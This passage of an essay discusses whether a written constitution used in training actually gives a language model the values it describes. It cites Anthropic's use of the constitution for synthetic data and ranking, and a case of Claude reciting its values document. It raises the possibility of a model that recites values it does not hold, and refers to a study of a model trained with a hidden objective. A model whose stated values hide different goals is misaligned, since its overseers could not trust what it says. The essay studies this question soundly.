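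Yudkowsky thought that commandments make sense only to a human listener, because people interpret them using emotions and common sense that a machine lacks. A language model trained on human writing has at least learned how people interpret such sentences, so his objection is now weaker. But a model can know how people would interpret a constitution without wanting what it describes.

Training is supposed to make what a program wants match what it does. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank the model's responses. Some of the text clearly gets into the weights. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that before the constitution was published, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its prompt, and that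 Anthropic confirmed the document had been part of training. This is good evidence that the model had learned the words, but a model could recite them without holding the values they describe. Ranking responses also rewards what a model writes, whatever its reasons.

The model with the hidden objective applied what it had read to cases it had never practised, which is some evidence that documents can do more. A model might extend the principles of a constitution to new cases in the same way, though that experiment concerned a much narrower objective. Developers can check the ban on bioweapons by asking for help with bioweapons in as many ways as they can think of. But they have to rely on what the model learned from the reasons to give it good judgment in situations nobody has thought of.
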